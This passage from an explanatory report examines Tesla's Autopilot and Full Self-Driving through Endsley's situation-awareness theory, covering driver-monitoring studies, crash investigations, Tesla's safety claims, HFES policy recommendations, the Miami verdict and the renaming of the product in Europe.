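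A camera that follows the driver's eyes would detect some of the inattention that a torque sensor misses. It should, for example, detect a driver who is using a phone with a knee pressed against the wheel. The Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied had a cabin camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor the driver, so we can't tell from their results how much it would help. Their drivers did change their behaviour to avoid the tone and the lockout, which suggests that people would also adapt to a stricter rule. But they might also learn exactly how long they can look away before the camera triggers a warning. A camera also can't detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

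Across these studies, Tesla's software has changed more than its driver monitoring. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a system in which the driver enters a destination and the car does the rest, including choosing lanes and crossing intersections. The driver must still supervise. Because the driver gives one command instead of many, there may be fewer chances to confuse one mode with another, but Endsley's model links such broad instructions to lower awareness.

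In 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had used the system for at least six months. Fifteen of them used it for 90% or more of their driving. One said he had fallen asleep and "almost missed a few seconds on the highway". Another said that on long drives "you could zone out", and a third felt nervous about going back to manual driving. These accounts show that the attention problems that concerned Endsley persisted with better software. They can't show how common such lapses are, because the participants were keen users whom the researchers found largely through social media and referrals.

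The same interviews help explain what keeps drivers alert. One driver said they never fully trusted the car because it handled familiar intersections the same way 98 times out of 100 and then did something different "out of the blue". Another became more alert after an unexpected manoeuvre, and a third had to rebuild trust after each software update. The MIT researchers suspected this effect in 2019, that the car's mistakes remind people to watch it.

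## What have Endsley and the human factors profession said about crashes and rules?

The studies of ordinary drivers recorded very few hazards that surprised a driver. Crash investigators can study cases where this did happen and reconstruct what the driver and the car did in the seconds before the crash, but they can't show how often automation leads to one. Endsley has spoken about such crashes briefly and in general terms. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the professional body Endsley once led, has asked for new rules.

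### The 2016 Florida crash

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer on. A truck coming the other way turned left across the road. The Tesla hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, which tore off the car's roof and killed Brown. Neither Brown nor the car had braked.

Two federal agencies investigated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety and can order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't enforce them.

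Brown had time to react. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. NHTSA estimated at least seven seconds in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). Brown's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the impact. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on during the trip.

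The car's emergency braking did not help because Tesla had built it to prevent rear-end collisions. The camera system recognised vehicles from a large set of images of their backs, and the radar looked for vehicles travelling in the same direction, so neither was suited to detecting the side of a crossing trailer. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed a system to brake for crossing traffic.

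NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect, but said this did not mean that no defect existed. It judged that Autopilot had worked as designed, and that Tesla had considered how drivers might misuse it and added safeguards.

In its September report, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention as causes, and attributed the inattention to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash by letting Brown disengage for so long and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Tesla told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let Brown switch it on elsewhere.

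The agencies differed partly because NHTSA was looking for a legal defect and the NTSB for causes. But they also disagreed about whether Tesla had done enough about drivers who stop paying attention. NHTSA gave weight to a September 2016 software update that changed the timing of the warnings and locked out drivers who ignored them. Even after that update, a driver on a divided highway could go three minutes without touching the wheel before the first visual warning. The NTSB objected to monitoring attention through the steering wheel at all, because a hand on the wheel shows little about where the driver is looking. The later studies of Tesla drivers support the NTSB's objection.

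The record supports excessive trust better than the other mechanisms in Endsley's theory. In April 2016 Brown had posted a video crediting Autopilot with saving him from a collision. Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* quotes him as saying, "I actually wasn't watching that direction." Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, but they never learned why Brown wasn't paying attention to the road. His mind may have wandered, or he may have been doing something else on purpose. Mode confusion seems unlikely, since he had adjusted the cruise control two minutes earlier and presumably knew it was on.

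NHTSA found more signs of mode confusion when it reviewed other Tesla crashes in which airbags had deployed during or just after Autopilot use. Some drivers had apparently tried and failed to switch Autopilot on, and others had switched it off by accident. Banks and colleagues later described both mistakes among the English drivers they studied. NHTSA judged the crashes it reviewed to be isolated events with different causes, and did not see a design defect in them.

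The same NHTSA report cites General Motors research in which drivers whose cars centred themselves perfectly in the lane may have taken slightly more long glances off the road than drivers whose cars did it imperfectly. The difference is uncertain, but it is in the direction that the automation conundrum predicts.

### Tesla's defence and its safety figures

Tesla says that the driver is responsible for watching the road, and that it makes this clear. It put warnings in the owner's manual, in an agreement that owners accepted before first using Autosteer, and in a message that appeared each time they switched it on. NHTSA accepted that these warnings existed but observed that drivers do not always read manuals. It wrote that manufacturers must therefore design with the inattentive driver in mind.

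Tesla also argued that Autopilot made driving safer overall. After the Florida crash, it said this was the first known death in more than 130 million miles of Autopilot use, compared with one death every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States.

This comparison is very weak. At the general rate, 130 million miles would produce about 1.4 deaths on average, so there would be one death or none about 60% of the time by chance. The urban planner who wrote the Undark article also objected that a Model S was newer and safer than the average car, and that people used Autopilot mostly in good weather on well-maintained roads. A fair test would compare Autopilot with people driving similar cars by hand in similar conditions.

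A second figure came from NHTSA's own report, which found that the rate of crashes that set off airbags fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer in its cars. But the calculation used all miles driven after installation, whether Autopilot was on or off. Only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation, so the before and after figures come largely from different cars. The drop therefore can't show what Autopilot contributed.

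Tesla has since made larger claims. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Tesla's German website describes the newer supervised system as "7x safer" than human drivers. According to a footnote, the comparison is with an estimated US average. The objection about easy roads is weaker here because this system also drives in cities, but the average American car is still older than a Tesla that can run it. The figure also measures the car and its supervising driver together, which is appropriate for a supervised system but doesn't show how safe the car would be alone.

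### Endsley's public comments

Endsley commented on Autopilot in *Humans don't know how to drive self-driving cars*, a Popular Science article about the Florida crash, first published in late 2016. Endsley said that when such automation makes an error, people tend to be out of the loop, and are slow to detect the problem and to understand how to correct it. Brown apparently never detected the problem. Endsley was describing a general human weakness and did not say who was to blame.

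Endsley was more pessimistic in the 2018 talk. On one slide, she warned that people who oversee automation "are likely to fail at this much too often" because they lose situation awareness, intentionally or not. On another, she compared Waymo's miles per disengagement with human drivers' miles per crash, as discussed earlier.

Disengagement figures also depend on how each company tests. Delphi's distance between disengagements fell from 41 miles in 2015 to 17.5 in 2016. Its software may have got worse, but the company may equally have moved its tests to harder roads.

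HFES used nearly the same figures in September 2018 and concluded that no automated vehicle came close to human performance, and that it would be "many years before they do". Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, and it reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The disengagement figures were therefore a poor guide to when driverless cars would arrive. Endsley's concern about supervised cars still stands, because Waymo's taxis do not rely on a passenger to take over.

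### What the society asked for

HFES used the Waymo comparison in its case against the AV START Act, a bill then before the US Senate. HFES did not name the author of its position paper or of the policy statement it approved on the same day. It quotes the automation conundrum in both as a summary of more than 30 studies, but neither this nor the overlap with Endsley's slides shows that Endsley wrote them.

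The bill, which never became law, would have let each manufacturer sell highly automated vehicles that were exempt from existing safety standards, up to 80,000 in the third year. The limit for other vehicles was 2,500. It would also have stopped states from making their own rules for these vehicles, which HFES (2018) considered dangerous because only the states were regulating their safety at the time. Manufacturers would have had to file safety reports, which HFES called "fairly toothless". The government could not have blocked a sale based on their contents.

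HFES also wanted manufacturers to keep steering wheels and pedals until automation had proved extremely reliable, so that a person could always override it. This is somewhat at odds with the society's own evidence that people are bad at taking over from automation. A steering wheel would help if a car got stuck or failed slowly, but it would help much less if a passenger looked up and saw a truck across the road.

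In a press release that October, HFES (2018) gave a simplified account of the Florida crash. It attributed the crash to overreliance, lack of engagement and inattention, and left out the truck driver's failure to yield. It also left out the NTSB's criticism of Autopilot's design, which would have helped HFES's argument.

The *Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Policy Statement on Autonomous and Semiautonomous Vehicles* (2018) had 12 recommendations. The society replaced it with a longer statement, *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (2.0)* (2022). The table compares their main recommendations for cars that a driver supervises.

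| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Driver and car together must be at least as safe as a human driver alone, including when the automation fails | Same standard, with testing by a third party before release |
| Driver monitoring | For test drivers only | For all drivers at Levels 2 and 3, with escalating alerts and lockouts |
| Displays | Current mode, mode changes, and what the car plans to do | Adds the system's confidence in its assessments and warnings of imminent failure |
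| Training | From the manufacturer, with more after software updates | Adds evidence that the training works on inexperienced users |
| Feature names | No demand | Common terms across manufacturers |
| Regulator's powers | No demand | NHTSA can order a manufacturer to stop unsafe operation |
| Crash data | No demand | A record of the last five seconds, including the automation's mode |

The demands on displays and training follow closely from Endsley's theory. A car that met the 2018 standard would give a conspicuous warning when a driver switched off Autosteer by steering around a branch.

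The testing standard is the most important demand and the hardest to meet. HFES says that people average about 495,000 miles between crashes. To be 95% confident that a supervised car did no worse, a manufacturer would need about 1.5 million miles without a crash. That is about 21 times the distance that drivers in Russell and colleagues' study covered with steering and speed both automated. To show the same for fatal crashes, the manufacturer would need nearly 300 million miles without one. Manufacturers would probably have to stage failures on a test track or in a simulator instead, but a short test would miss the habits that drivers develop over weeks of ownership.

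The five-second record also looks too short. It would have shown that Brown did not brake, but it would have missed the first seconds in which he could have seen the truck and his long stretches with no hands on the wheel. Investigators needed Tesla's own data for both.

HFES has a professional interest in some of these proposals, since it also asked that panels evaluating automated vehicles include human factors experts with advanced degrees and ten years' experience. The demand still deserves consideration, because the NTSB also criticised Tesla over a similar problem.

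The 2022 statement is still the society's latest on vehicles. According to HFES's *Advocacy and Public Policy* page, the society made a similar argument about AI in general in October 2023, warning that AI systems can bias people's decisions and reduce their awareness of a situation.

### The Miami trial

In November 2021, HFES (2021) and three other organisations wrote to the US transport secretary in support of Missy Cummings, an engineering professor whom NHTSA had appointed as a safety adviser. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Cummings "extremely biased against Tesla". Christopher Reid, then the society's president, signed the letter for HFES, and Endsley did not sign it.

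Cummings later testified against Tesla in a federal court in Miami, in a case about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

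According to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*, Cummings told the jury that drivers had been ignoring Autopilot's warnings before the crash. She said other manufacturers already used location data to block their systems on unsuitable roads. The NTSB had recommended such restrictions in 2017. Tesla answered that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee was entirely at fault because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla had won two earlier trials in California by blaming the driver.

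Tesla lost this time, in August 2025. The jury found it 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The breakdown comes from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to throw it out, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million.

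The verdict is a judgment about what Tesla owed the public, not a test of Endsley's theory. McGee's own account is more useful for that. Cummings said McGee had described the car as a copilot that would stop for obstacles. A driver facing blame has a reason to say this, but if he believed it while his foot was on the accelerator, he was mistaken about what the car would do, and Tesla's main defence describes a case of mode confusion.

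### Later crashes and investigations

NHTSA became stricter about Autopilot after 2017. It opened another investigation in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the system's warnings and checks on drivers.

In February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked across a California motorway to protect the scene of an earlier accident. The driver died and his brother was badly hurt. Tesla settled the resulting lawsuit in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential, and no jury decided what part Autopilot had played.

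In March 2026 a Model Y turning left at an intersection in Batavia, Illinois, hit an oncoming pickup truck, and a passenger in the Tesla died. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, quotes Tesla's report to NHTSA, which lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The quoted entries do not name Full Self-Driving, but it is the likelier system because Autosteer was not built to turn at intersections. Manufacturers must report any crash in which driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver could have taken over before the turn. Tesla withheld the software version and the description of the crash as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell whether the driver or the software made the turn.

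In Texas, a Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A count of crashes "involving Autopilot" could include this one, although the driver was controlling the speed. The driver may have misunderstood the mode or hit the wrong pedal.

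### The dispute over names

Critics have long argued that Tesla's product names encourage drivers to trust the cars too much. In a statement attached to the Florida report, NTSB member Christopher Hart wrote that airline pilots know they still have work to do when an autopilot is on, but the public may conclude from the name that the car needs no attention. NHTSA had declined to consider the name in its own inquiry. In May 2025 the judge in the fire truck case found the name misleading, in a ruling that let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed.

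The name "Full Self-Driving" implies even more capability than "Autopilot." Tesla is defending a lawsuit by buyers who say its claims about self-driving deceived them. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla argues that nobody has proved that all of these buyers saw the statement in question.

Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading in October 2026, because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains responsible for the car. Tesla had already offered to change the name, and now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Moon (2026), in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*, links the change to Tesla's efforts to win approval in more countries. According to Lambert, Germany agreed to support approval across the EU, and the two sides agreed that the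 system could exceed the speed limit by at most 10%. In the United States, the name is still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The new name is more accurate and may help people who are deciding whether to buy the system or are using it for the first time. It will probably matter less to someone who has owned the car for a year. Endsley says trust depends heavily on how reliable a system seems and how recently it failed, and an owner learns both from driving.
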